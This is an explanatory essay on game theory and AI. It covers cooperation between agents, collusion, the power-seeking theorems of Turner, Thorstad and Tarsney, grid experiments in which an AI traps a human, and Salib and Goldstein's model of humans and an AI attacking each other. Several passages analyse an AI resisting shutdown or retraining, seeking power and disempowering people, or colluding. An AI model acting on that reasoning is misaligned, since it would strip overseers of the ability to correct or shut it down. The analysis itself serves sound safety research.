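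That proves such games exist, but not that they are common. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, and the average result improved as the agents' goals became more similar. However, the simulation fixed in advance how much of the achievable welfare the agents would reach together. It therefore shows that similar goals make better outcomes available. It doesn't show whether agents following their own incentives would reach them.

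### How much concern would stop it

Suppose training gives both agents a positive w. The numbers in the table are utilities, so w here measures how much an agent cares about what its partner wants. An agent that undercuts a tie gains 1, and its partner loses 3. If w is at least 1/3, the agent has no incentive to undercut.

In the café, Ana needed the same weight to put her tips in the jar. A higher weight made sharing dominant there, but it doesn't make 7 dominant here. An agent that raises its quality alone from a tie loses its own bonus of 2 and gives the partner 2 more, which lowers its utility at any w below 1. Every tie, including the one at 0, is therefore an equilibrium for weights from 1/3 up to 1.

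As in the stag hunt, which tie they reach depends on trust. Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose either some level or the level just below it. Choosing the higher level is better when the chance that the partner does so is more than

(2 − 2w) / (1 + w).

At w = 0.5 the required trust is 2/3. A drop straight from 7 to 0 is much less tempting, because if the partner will choose either 7 or 0, the agent prefers 7 as long as the chance that the partner chooses 7 is above about one in ten. So agents with moderate concern for each other are unlikely to drop to 0 all at once, but they might drop one step at a time if each is a little unsure of the other. At w = 1 the required trust falls to zero, because an agent that cares about its partner as much as itself loses nothing by choosing 7, whatever its partner does.

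The weight of 1/3 also depends on how finely the agents can adjust their quality. With a bonus B and a step d, undercutting gains the agent B/2 − d and costs its partner B/2 + d, so the threshold is

w = (B − 2d) / (B + 2d).

If the bonus stays at 4, shrinking the steps to 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.90. Giving agents finer control, which most engineers would consider an improvement, can bring back an incentive to defect that training had removed.

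Training could also make the agents care more about the quality of the service. If each agent valued a unit of quality more than twice as much as it does now, it would no longer gain by undercutting the other by a whole step. But however much an agent cared about quality, it would have no reason to move away from (0, 0) on its own, because raising only one of the two parts doesn't improve the service.

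Game theorists know this game as the traveler's dilemma, from a 1994 story by the economist Kaushik Basu. An airline loses identical items belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim between 2 and 100. It pays both the lower claim, adding 2 for the traveller who claimed less and taking 2 from the one who claimed more. Subtracting 2 from every utility in the quality game gives these payoffs.

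The only equilibrium is for both travellers to claim 2. *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (2024) reports that people typically claim amounts in the mid-90s, and that their claims move towards the equilibrium when the experimenter raises the penalty. The size of the penalty doesn't change the equilibrium for selfish players, but it does change how much players must care about each other to stop undercutting. A penalty of 2 requires a w of 1/3, and a penalty of 20 requires 0.90. However, the experiments don't prove that concern for the other player causes this behaviour, since people may be unsure that they prefer claiming 99 to claiming 100 when the choice makes so little difference to their payoff.

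This game would be a good way to measure an agent's w because its threshold is so easy to adjust. Liu and colleagues tested language models on versions of it with 8 to 64 possible claims and bonuses of different sizes. By the same arithmetic, the w needed to stop undercutting ranges from 0.08 to 0.86 across their games.

### Two charities with different favourites

The agents in the quality game each want a bonus for themselves, which is at least a little selfish. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's second example, nobody wants anything for themselves. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Fund 1 values cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 values cleaning those of Town 2 at 3. These are their utilities, in thousands:

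| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 cleans Town 1** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, R = 40, P = 30 and S = 20. A dollar for the climate is worth 2 to each fund, or 4 to the pair, while a dollar for one town's streets is worth 3 to that town's fund and nothing to the other. Each fund therefore cleans its own town, although both would prefer that they both give to the climate. Ana and Ben faced the same problem when she gave everything to a cat shelter and he gave everything to a school, but they had no cause in common. The funds agree completely about the climate and still defect because each values its own town's streets slightly more.

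Several changes of values would remove the dilemma. If each fund valued the other's utility at more than half its own, a dollar for the climate would be worth more than 3 to it, and giving to the climate would be dominant. Giving to the climate would also be dominant for a fund that valued its own town's streets at less than 2 units per dollar. Training could also make each fund value street cleaning in either town at 3 units per dollar. The funds would then have identical goals and would go on cleaning streets as before, but each would value the result at 60, more than the 40 it could get from climate work. Cleaning streets, which had been defection, would now be the best thing they could do together.

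The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a general lesson from cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one such case, two parents can each either help their own child or give a greater benefit to the other's child. Ordinary morality tells parents to put their own children first, but if both do so, both children end up worse off than if neither had. Parfit traced the problem to moral views that give different people different aims. It can't arise when everyone successfully follows a view that gives them all the same aim, such as that all the children do well. He thought ordinary morality should be revised for such cases, so that parents do what is better for all their children.

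The funds could also cooperate without changing their values. Each could promise its money to the climate on condition that the other does the same, which changes the available actions. If AI systems manage the funds and can read each other's programs, they may not need a contract. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs always cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and the rest copy it. Against this program, a fund whose program always cleaned its own streets would get an average of 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.2, compared with 40 for cooperating.

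The two funds might also run copies of the same software. Some decision theorists would say that an AI manager should then treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. If it thinks the probability that the copy will make the same choice is above 3/4, it expects a better result from giving to the climate. Others reply that its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so cleaning the streets is better whatever the copy does. So two agents with the same values in the same environment could act differently because they disagree about how to reason.

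### Agents that serve rival users

Many AI agents will act for different people, and an agent that faithfully serves its user takes on that user's conflicts. Sourbut and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or a road along the beach. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach:

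| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each car values the routes exactly as its passenger does. The motorway is then dominant for both cars, and they get 6 in total when they could have had 8. Neither car has disobeyed anyone, and the passengers would have been in the same jam if they had driven themselves.

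A manufacturer could train each car to value the other passenger's journey. With w above 1/3, a car would take the beach road if it knew that the other was on the motorway. But its passenger gets 2 that way and would have got 3 in the jam, and might reasonably ask whose car it is. Making an agent more considerate than its user also makes it less faithful to that user. (The cars would still have to settle which of them gives way, because for any w below 1 each would rather be the one on the motorway.)

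Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, where an agent doesn't do what its user wants, from problems of cooperation, where agents that do what their users want get bad results together. They prove that even perfect control can leave the users with almost none of the welfare available to them. Perfect cooperation between the agents can still be unfair to the users. If the cars maximise the sum of their utilities and Car 1 reports its passenger's wishes on a scale twice as large, Car 1 will always get the motorway. Turner's readers raised this problem when they asked how to compare one person's payoffs with another's.

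Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a larger case in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. On a Friday evening in San Francisco, three competing AI systems make phantom reservations to guarantee their own users a seat. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Each system does well at the job it was given. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system can match its specification perfectly, including its values, and still make things worse once it acts among others that adapt to it.

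The main things that stop a person from reserving a table at ten restaurants and cancelling nine are the hour it takes on the phone and the feeling that it is rude. An AI assistant can do it in seconds. To hold back where its user would have, it would need to share the user's embarrassment as well as the wish for a good table. Delegation can therefore strengthen the incentive to defect, both by making the action easier and by leaving out some of the user's scruples.

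### Critch and Christiano

The alignment researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano argued in 2021 about whether failures like these show that some of the agents were misaligned. They were discussing a story by Critch in which automated companies trade more and more with each other. The companies' boards stop checking on their AI chief executives because checking slows a company down. Every board wishes the others would start checking again, but they never reach an agreement, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch presented this mainly as a failure of bargaining between systems that were each fairly well aligned, and he wanted more researchers to work on bargaining.

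Christiano thought that the systems in the story were badly misaligned, because each could have done something much better for its own shareholders, knew this, and didn't do it. To him, a chief executive that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment research tries to solve. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that rounding a number close to 1 up to 1 is dangerous, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano was willing to talk in degrees, but maintained that the story was dangerous only to the extent that the systems were misaligned.

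His argument suggests a useful test, which is whether the agent had an option that its own user would have preferred, given what everyone else did. In Critch's story the agent seems to have had one, since a chief executive could warn its board or hand back resources when the board asks for them. In the quality game, once both agents are at 0, neither has such an option. Christiano therefore seems right about the story, and Critch is right that a group can fail without a misaligned member.

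An aligned agent could still warn its user before the game begins that both sides are heading for 0, and propose a deal. One participant in the discussion argued that governments with honest AI advisers would hear about a coming catastrophe in time, and that a handful of powerful states could agree to prevent it. Another replied that leaders might hand military decisions to systems that are excellent at many other things but poor at bargaining, and that a conflict could then move too fast for anyone to step in. They disagreed mostly about whether people would have the warning and time to change the game, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

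### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by how the agents' objectives are related and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although other people need them to compete, as with sellers in a market.

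The distinction matters because changing agents' values helps with only some of these failures. To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different traffic rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as American drivers do, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both were trying to let the vehicle through, so making them care more about each other would not have helped.

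Hammond and colleagues also count agents with approximately the same objective under miscoordination. This is safe for two drivers who each gain a few seconds by overtaking and could both die in a collision, but not for the quality game, where the failure at w = 0 is a conflict however small the bonus, provided the steps are small enough. They also warn elsewhere in their report that aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes. The distinction matters for more capable AI because they expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but think that conflict may get worse. In the quality game, agents that aren't capable enough to notice that they would gain by undercutting would provide a better service than more capable ones.

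Two petrol stations that keep undercutting each other by a cent are in much the same race to the bottom as the players in the quality game, but this race benefits drivers. After German stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, according to an investigation that Hammond and colleagues cite. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to stop competing. Training the two algorithms to value each other's profits would make such collusion worse, although the same training would have improved the service in the quality game.

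Concern for the people outside the game works better in both cases, because it would give the two service agents less reason to undercut and the two petrol stations less reason to keep prices high. An agent can be generous to its partner at someone else's expense, as some teams of language models have been, so whoever trains such agents has to decide whose payoffs w should cover as well as how large w should be.

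## Actions that are useful for most goals

In every game so far, some utility function removes the incentive to defect. The structure of the world might still make certain actions useful under most utility functions. This claim is weaker than the claim that the environment alone creates the incentive, and much harder to dismiss. If it is true, an agent whose values nobody chose carefully would probably have a reason to take those actions, and a developer who wanted to prevent this would have to train it towards one of the utility functions under which they are not useful.

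Juggins wrote that resources and continued operation help with a great many goals. Philosophers call such things convergent instrumental goals, because agents with different aims converge on them. Survival is the usual example, since a machine that has stopped running can't pursue its goals. But there are infinitely many possible utility functions, so it isn't obvious what it means for an action to be useful under most of them.

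### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made "most goals" precise by counting the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. Alex Turner also defined defection.

A small example contains much of the idea. A robot stands in a corridor. On the left is a cupboard where its owner will switch it off for good. On the right is a hall with doors to a kitchen, a workshop and a garden, and the robot can settle in any of the three. It cares only about where it ends up, so its reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each end state. Suppose the numbers are 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them, and the best move depends only on which state gets the 10:

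| End state worth 10 | Number of assignments | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Left |
| Kitchen | 6 | Right |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |
| Garden | 6 | Right |

Going right is best in 18 of the 24 assignments, and any four different numbers would give the same count. If some of the numbers are equal, the two moves may tie, but left is never better in more assignments than right. For example, a robot that dislikes one state and likes the other three equally has a reason to go right if it dislikes being off, and otherwise has no reason to prefer either direction.

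For any reward function under which left is strictly better, swapping the rewards for being off and for the kitchen makes right strictly better, because the kitchen is then worth more than being off. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

Turner and colleagues prove that this works in any finite environment where the futures open after one move contain a copy of the futures open after the other. A copy means the same futures with some states relabelled, as the kitchen stands in for the cupboard here. The two moves must also lead to places that the agent can't reach in some other way. Under these conditions, at least as many reassignments favour the move with more options as favour the other move. The theorem doesn't give the ratio, which is three to one in the corridor.

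The count assumes that the robot cares about later positions as well as the next one. A robot that cared only about its next position would compare the cupboard with the hall, and each has the higher reward in half of the assignments. Keeping options open is useful only to an agent that cares about what comes later, so the argument already depends on one fact about the agent's values.

People worry about how this applies to shutdown. Researchers often model shutdown as a state from which an agent can reach no others, whereas an agent that keeps running can reach many. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If we keep the rules of the game and vary the rewards, most reward functions make it best not to run into a ghost immediately, including functions unrelated to the original score.

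### Power as average attainable value

The same paper introduces a measure of how much an agent can do from a given state, which its authors write as POWER. Take many reward functions, work out how much reward the agent could collect from that state under each one if it acted perfectly, and average the results. In symbols,

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

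In the corridor example, suppose that each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and that the robot is very patient. In the cupboard, the robot can only get the reward for being off, so its POWER is that reward's average, 0.5. In the hall, it can get the best of three random rewards, so its POWER is 0.75. In the corridor, it can reach all four end states, so its POWER is 0.8.

Actions that lead to more POWER usually suit more reward functions, but not always. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a path that leads directly to two end states and a path to a hub that leads to those two and a third. The hub has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct path is better with probability 2/3 when the rewards are random, because going through the hub only adds a delay unless the third end state is the best one.

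### From most reward functions to one agent

The theorem partly supports the claim about environments. The corridor example specifies almost nothing about what the robot wants, and the map alone makes going right the better move in 18 of the 24 assignments. But in the other six, the robot does best by letting its owner switch it off.

The theorem gives a proportion of reward functions. That proportion is a probability for a particular robot only if the process that produced the robot's values was equally likely to produce any of the 24 assignments. If the owner writes a 10 next to "off" and the robot adopts that reward, it goes left, and the 18 assignments that put the 10 elsewhere have no effect on what it does.

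Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines having a chance to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the outcomes, and 18 of them favour a crime. It would be silly to conclude that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, or that he would grow more dangerous if somebody added more crimes to the list, because his upbringing did not assign his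 values at random. Thorstad thinks that a capable AI system, even with imperfect training, could learn just as reliably that it is better to be off than to disempower humanity.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls the underlying problem "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents, so they show at most that those people need to use some judgement.

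His comparison with the old lady assumes that the upbringing worked, but people who worry about AI worry that the training won't. Suppose that nine times in ten, training gives the robot the intended rewards, with a 10 for being off, and the tenth time it shuffles them at random. The robot then avoids the cupboard in 0.1 × 3/4 = 7.5 per cent of cases with three rooms off the hall, and in just under 10 per cent with a thousand. Adding rooms can't raise the figure above 10 per cent, because the training fails only one time in ten. In this model the map strongly affects what a robot with the wrong values will do, but not how often training produces such a robot.

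Real training failures don't look much like random reassignments of utility either. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees quickly where they were plentiful, then deforested places where they weren't. Both agents ended up with goals close to the intended ones, so random reassignment is a poor model of their mistakes. That isn't entirely reassuring, because the second agent still destroyed the forest.

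### What counts as an option

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can move freely but never leave. Suppose the cupboard in the corridor contains ten dream states, and the robot counts a different kind of sheep in each. There are now 13 end states, and left is best in ten thirteenths of the assignments.

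If this really made most agents go left, the danger would be easy to fix. If it didn't, the reason would presumably be that a sensible agent would regard all ten dreams as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second answer, but it undermines the original count, which treated the kitchen, the workshop and the garden as three separate chances of finding something the robot wants. An agent that regarded the three rooms as much the same would count only one option for "on" and one for "off".

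The objection weakens the theorem but leaves it some force. Ten dreams about counting sheep differ in almost nothing that people train AI systems to care about, whereas a working robot can affect dinner, the furniture and the roses. A goal that concerns the outside world is therefore more likely to require one of the rooms than one of the dreams. But this reply depends on a judgement about which goals are likely, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

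An agent can also want to stay on without wanting to take over, because an action can help with many of its goals without being its best action overall. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the earlier games' terms, the loot has instrumental value to him, but his w for the bank's customers outweighs it. He argues that showing AI systems threaten humanity requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

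### Turner's change of mind

Turner later doubted his framework for a different reason. The theorem describes optimal policies, meaning the best behaviour for a given reward function. In an online discussion, another researcher objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex, and that no actual agent will come near it. The goals an agent learns may also differ greatly from the reward function that trained it. A neural network with random initial settings, trained on a random reward function, would probably get stuck on some simple behaviour and never form long-term goals.

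Turner replied at the time that it helps to understand ideal agents first, just as a physicist might start with a simplified model. He has since written that the critic was very right, and that his own error made his work far less influential than it could have been. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about the utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

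This means the theorem is no longer about the reward function, which developers can choose. If Turner is right, we would need to know which internal goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by counting assignments.

### A more general defence

A more recent defence of the idea, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), allows any utility function over final outcomes and doesn't use rewards. Tarsney asks what an agent would choose if its utility function were random, meaning that no outcome is favoured over another, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

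His simplest result covers choices where one option offers everything the other does and more. In these cases, the environment comes closest to determining the best choice by itself. Suppose the hall also has an off switch, and a robot that goes right can now reach all four end states, including the one on the left. If the robot only cares about where it ends up, going right is at least as good under all 24 assignments and strictly better under 18.

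Tarsney applies the result to survival. Surviving rarely removes an option, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may expand what an agent can do in every direction. Tarsney shows that if they do, a random agent will almost certainly choose to have more of them.

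The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that results like these can be trivial, because power is obviously useful if it just means the ability to achieve your ends. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also have implications for how much risk an agent should take. Suppose the robot values the garden at 10, being off at 4 and being destroyed at 0, and a rotten floorboard on the way to the hall might destroy it. It should go right as long as the chance of this is below 60 per cent. If it valued being off at 9, it should accept a risk of no more than 10 per cent. The map makes the hall attractive in both cases, but how much the robot should risk to get there depends on its values.

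Real choices usually make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose the robot can't pick its end state but can influence a random draw among the four. One button removes a state of its choice and leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other button raises one state's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each.

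| Robot's values | Remove one state | Boost one state |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three states, dislikes one (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one state, dislikes three (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad result, while one that is hard to please wants to make the one good result more likely. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what random agents will choose unless we already know something about their values.

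He thinks the idea is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want this power unless it was already content or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The idea is much less predictive in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

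Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, whatever it leads to. This is the same fixed dislike m, applied to a different act. With the off switch in the hall, a robot whose dislike of going right outweighed its expected gain would still turn left, so even this map doesn't guarantee the incentive. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. But he doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, so his defence leaves the same gap as Turner's theorem.

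### Two agents on a grid

One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. According to Thorstad, Gallow even thinks that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

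In 2022 Edouard Harris, with help from Simon Suo, put two learning agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The first grid has 3 × 3 cells. The agents move at the same time and can share a cell, so neither can block the other. Since each agent can be in any of the nine cells, there are 81 joint states. An agent's reward function gives each joint state a random value between 0 and 1.

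The human agent trains first, learning the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI agent moves at random, as if the AI were part of nature. The experimenters then freeze the human's policies and train the AI against them, also for many reward functions. This order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than humans that their policies would seem fixed.

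POWER is the reward an agent can expect from a given state, averaged over many goals. The AI's POWER is calculated as if the AI plays its best against the human. The human's POWER is calculated as if the human keeps the policies learned before the AI could act, so it measures how well people would do in a world that had changed around them.

When the two agents had identical reward functions, their POWER was equal in every state because they always received the same reward at the same time. The human also benefited slightly when the AI, the more capable agent, had more freedom of movement. The human's POWER was 0.914 when the human was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and 0.921 when they swapped places.

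When the two agents' goals were independent, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and less when the AI had more options. The AI also had the most POWER in the centre, but the human's position had almost no effect on the AI's POWER, probably because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policies from anywhere. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their final goals were unrelated. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default.

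The experimenters then mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards in some fraction of the draws and independent rewards in the rest. As that fraction grew, the correlation in POWER rose steadily from −0.5 to 1, reaching zero when the correlation between the goals was about 0.2. An AI that added the human's rewards to its own with a w of about 0.2 would have goals with the same correlation, but the experimenters didn't mix rewards that way, and they warn that the result depends heavily on the method.

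The figure of 0.2 shouldn't be taken as a safety target. A correlation averages over all states, so an AI could agree with a human about most of them while its favourite state was the human's worst. A capable AI would try to reach that state. The post acknowledges this problem and says correlation would be useless for measuring alignment in a real application.

Agents with unrelated goals compete on this grid, even though they can walk through each other, because each agent's rewards depend on the joint state. The human's rewards change whenever the AI moves, and an AI in the centre is better placed to steer the pair towards the states it prefers. If each agent cared only about its own cell, the AI's position would not affect the human, and the same grid would produce no conflict. So the "default" depends on the sort of goals sampled, just as the count of end states did.

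### Forbidding the agents to share a cell

In a sequel, Harris moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and gave them independent goals throughout. He compared agents with short and long planning horizons, both when they could share a cell and when they couldn't. When they could share a cell, the agents' POWER was negatively correlated at both planning horizons, though less so for the far-sighted agents. The short-sighted human had the most POWER when it was at a junction and the AI was at a dead end.

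The new rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each could now get in the other's way, so both had less POWER when they stood side by side. Their POWER was still negatively correlated, but less strongly, because they now had a shared interest in avoiding each other.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, where an AI standing at the exit can trap the human. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the states where the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block it, and the human's POWER was low in those states. Signs of this tactic appeared rather suddenly as the experimenters made the agents more patient.

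Whether the rule eases the conflict depends on both the rule, which is part of the environment, and the agents' patience, which is part of what they value. In Gathering, too, patient agents were the ones that learned to attack their rivals. The grid experiments are small, and Harris describes the results as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. They show that this kind of conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but not how often it would arise elsewhere.

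### Identical goals and poor information

A reader of the first post raised a problem for the reassuring result about identical goals. Suppose two agents want to build exactly the same house, but neither can see how the other works inside. Each might reason that if it were destroyed, the house might not turn out right. Each would therefore gather materials to protect itself, and the two might fight over materials even though they want the same thing.

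Harris admitted that the model barely addresses this question. The AI trains with perfect information about the human's policy, and the human trains without considering that the AI exists, so neither is ever uncertain about the other.

A small example shows how doubt could produce the fight. Two builders share a stock of timber, and each can either share it freely or lock it up for its own use. The house is worth 100 to both if they share, 90 if one of them locks up the timber, and 60 if both try to and waste effort on the struggle. But each builder also thinks that the other might be an impostor, who would take any timber within reach and leave no house at all:

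| | Partner shares | Partner locks up timber | Partner is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder shares** | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| **Builder locks up timber** | 90 | 60 | 60 |

If each builder is certain that the other is genuine, sharing is dominant. If each is only 60 per cent sure, locking up the timber is better whatever a genuine partner would do. If a genuine partner would share, sharing is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and locking up the timber is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78. If a genuine partner would lock it up, sharing is worth 54 and locking it up is worth 60. Both builders therefore lock up their timber and get a house worth 60 instead of one worth 100. Sharing becomes dominant again only when each is more than 6/7 (about 86 per cent) sure of the other.

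Neither builder has defected in Turner's sense. They only look selfish, as Ana did when she wrongly suspected the café owner. Doubts about competence would have the same effect, because a builder who trusts its partner's intentions may still expect the partner to ruin the timber.

The builders already value the house identically, so they need evidence about each other, such as a record of earlier work or a way to inspect each other's programs. The evidence has to be hard to fake, because an impostor would also have reason to produce it.

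## Humans and an AI that could attack each other

Two builders who want the same house may fight over timber because neither can be sure of the other. Humans and a powerful AI could have the same doubts about each other, and conflicting goals as well. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law would leave the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma in which each tries to destroy the other. (Salib is a legal scholar and Goldstein a philosopher.)

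### Attack or ignore

The game has two players, humans and an AI, and treats each as a single decision-maker. The AI's goals conflict with human goals, and it can anticipate what others will do. The game also assumes that the AI is roughly as capable as people, since people could switch off a much weaker system and might pose no threat to a much stronger one.

Each player can attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, such as shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker would try to disempower the other side for good, since a weaker attack would invite a reprisal. These are the payoffs, with the humans' first:

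| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks too. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

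This order of payoffs follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker can use resources that the other side would have consumed, attacks destroy some of what there is to win, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does.

An AI is legally its developer's property, so the company may delete or retrain it at will, and the police and courts would take the company's side. The company benefits from replacing a faulty AI with a better one, but the old AI could retaliate against anyone who might help the company. The AI has a reason to resist shutdown because it could not pursue its goals afterward.

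Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could also model the situation as a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they chose. They prefer the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many conflicts where no government keeps the peace and is the hardest game to escape. The difficulty of escaping a prisoner's dilemma is a good reason to prepare for one, but it is not evidence that humans and AI will be in one.

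### Goals and power in the numbers

Suppose the numbers are units of resources. If neither side attacks, each has 3,000 of the 6,000 units. If only one side attacks, the attack destroys 1,000 units and the attacker gets the other 5,000. If both attack, they destroy 4,000. These outcomes depend on weapons and defences, so they would stay the same if the AI's goals changed.

The conflict of goals comes from the assumption that neither side gets any value from what the other does with its resources. But Salib and Goldstein treat the conflict as a matter of degree, pointing out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.

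Let the weight w stand for this overlap. The payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of an earlier matrix multiplied by a thousand, so a side again needs a w above 2/3 to ignore a peaceful opponent and above 1/4 to ignore an attacker. These are the utilities at three levels of overlap:

| w | Both ignore | Attack a side that ignores | Ignore a side that attacks | Both attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
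| 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 4,200 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | Chicken |
| 0.8 | 5,400 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 | Ignoring is dominant |

The weapons are the same in every row, but the incentives change. At 40 per cent, each side would rather give way than have a war, but would still like to be the only attacker. At 80 per cent, humans do better to leave the AI running because most of what it does is useful to them, and the AI does better to leave humans alone.

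Both sides' incentives change in this table because the overlap runs both ways. Training might achieve only half of that. Suppose an AI comes to dislike attacking people so much that it never would, but still spends its 3,000 units on making paperclips that nobody wants. Humans who know this get 3,000 by ignoring it and 5,000 by shutting it down, so they shut it down. That is far better for people than a war, but it means that becoming harmless doesn't protect an AI from attack. (Whether the shutdown is a defection in Turner's sense depends on the AI's weight in the group's total. It is one if a unit for the AI counts for more than two thirds of a unit for humans.)

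Changes in power can also change the game. Suppose the AI needs people to run its power stations and people need the AI for much of their industry, so that a lone attacker ends up with 2,500 units instead of 5,000. Even with w at 0, neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent, and the game is a stag hunt. But if only the AI depends on the other side, humans still gain by attacking. The AI expects this, so it attacks too, even though it would prefer peace.

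The balance of power may also shift over time. Salib and Goldstein warn that humans who expect the AI to grow stronger have a reason to attack while they are still more powerful.

### Changing the law instead of the AI

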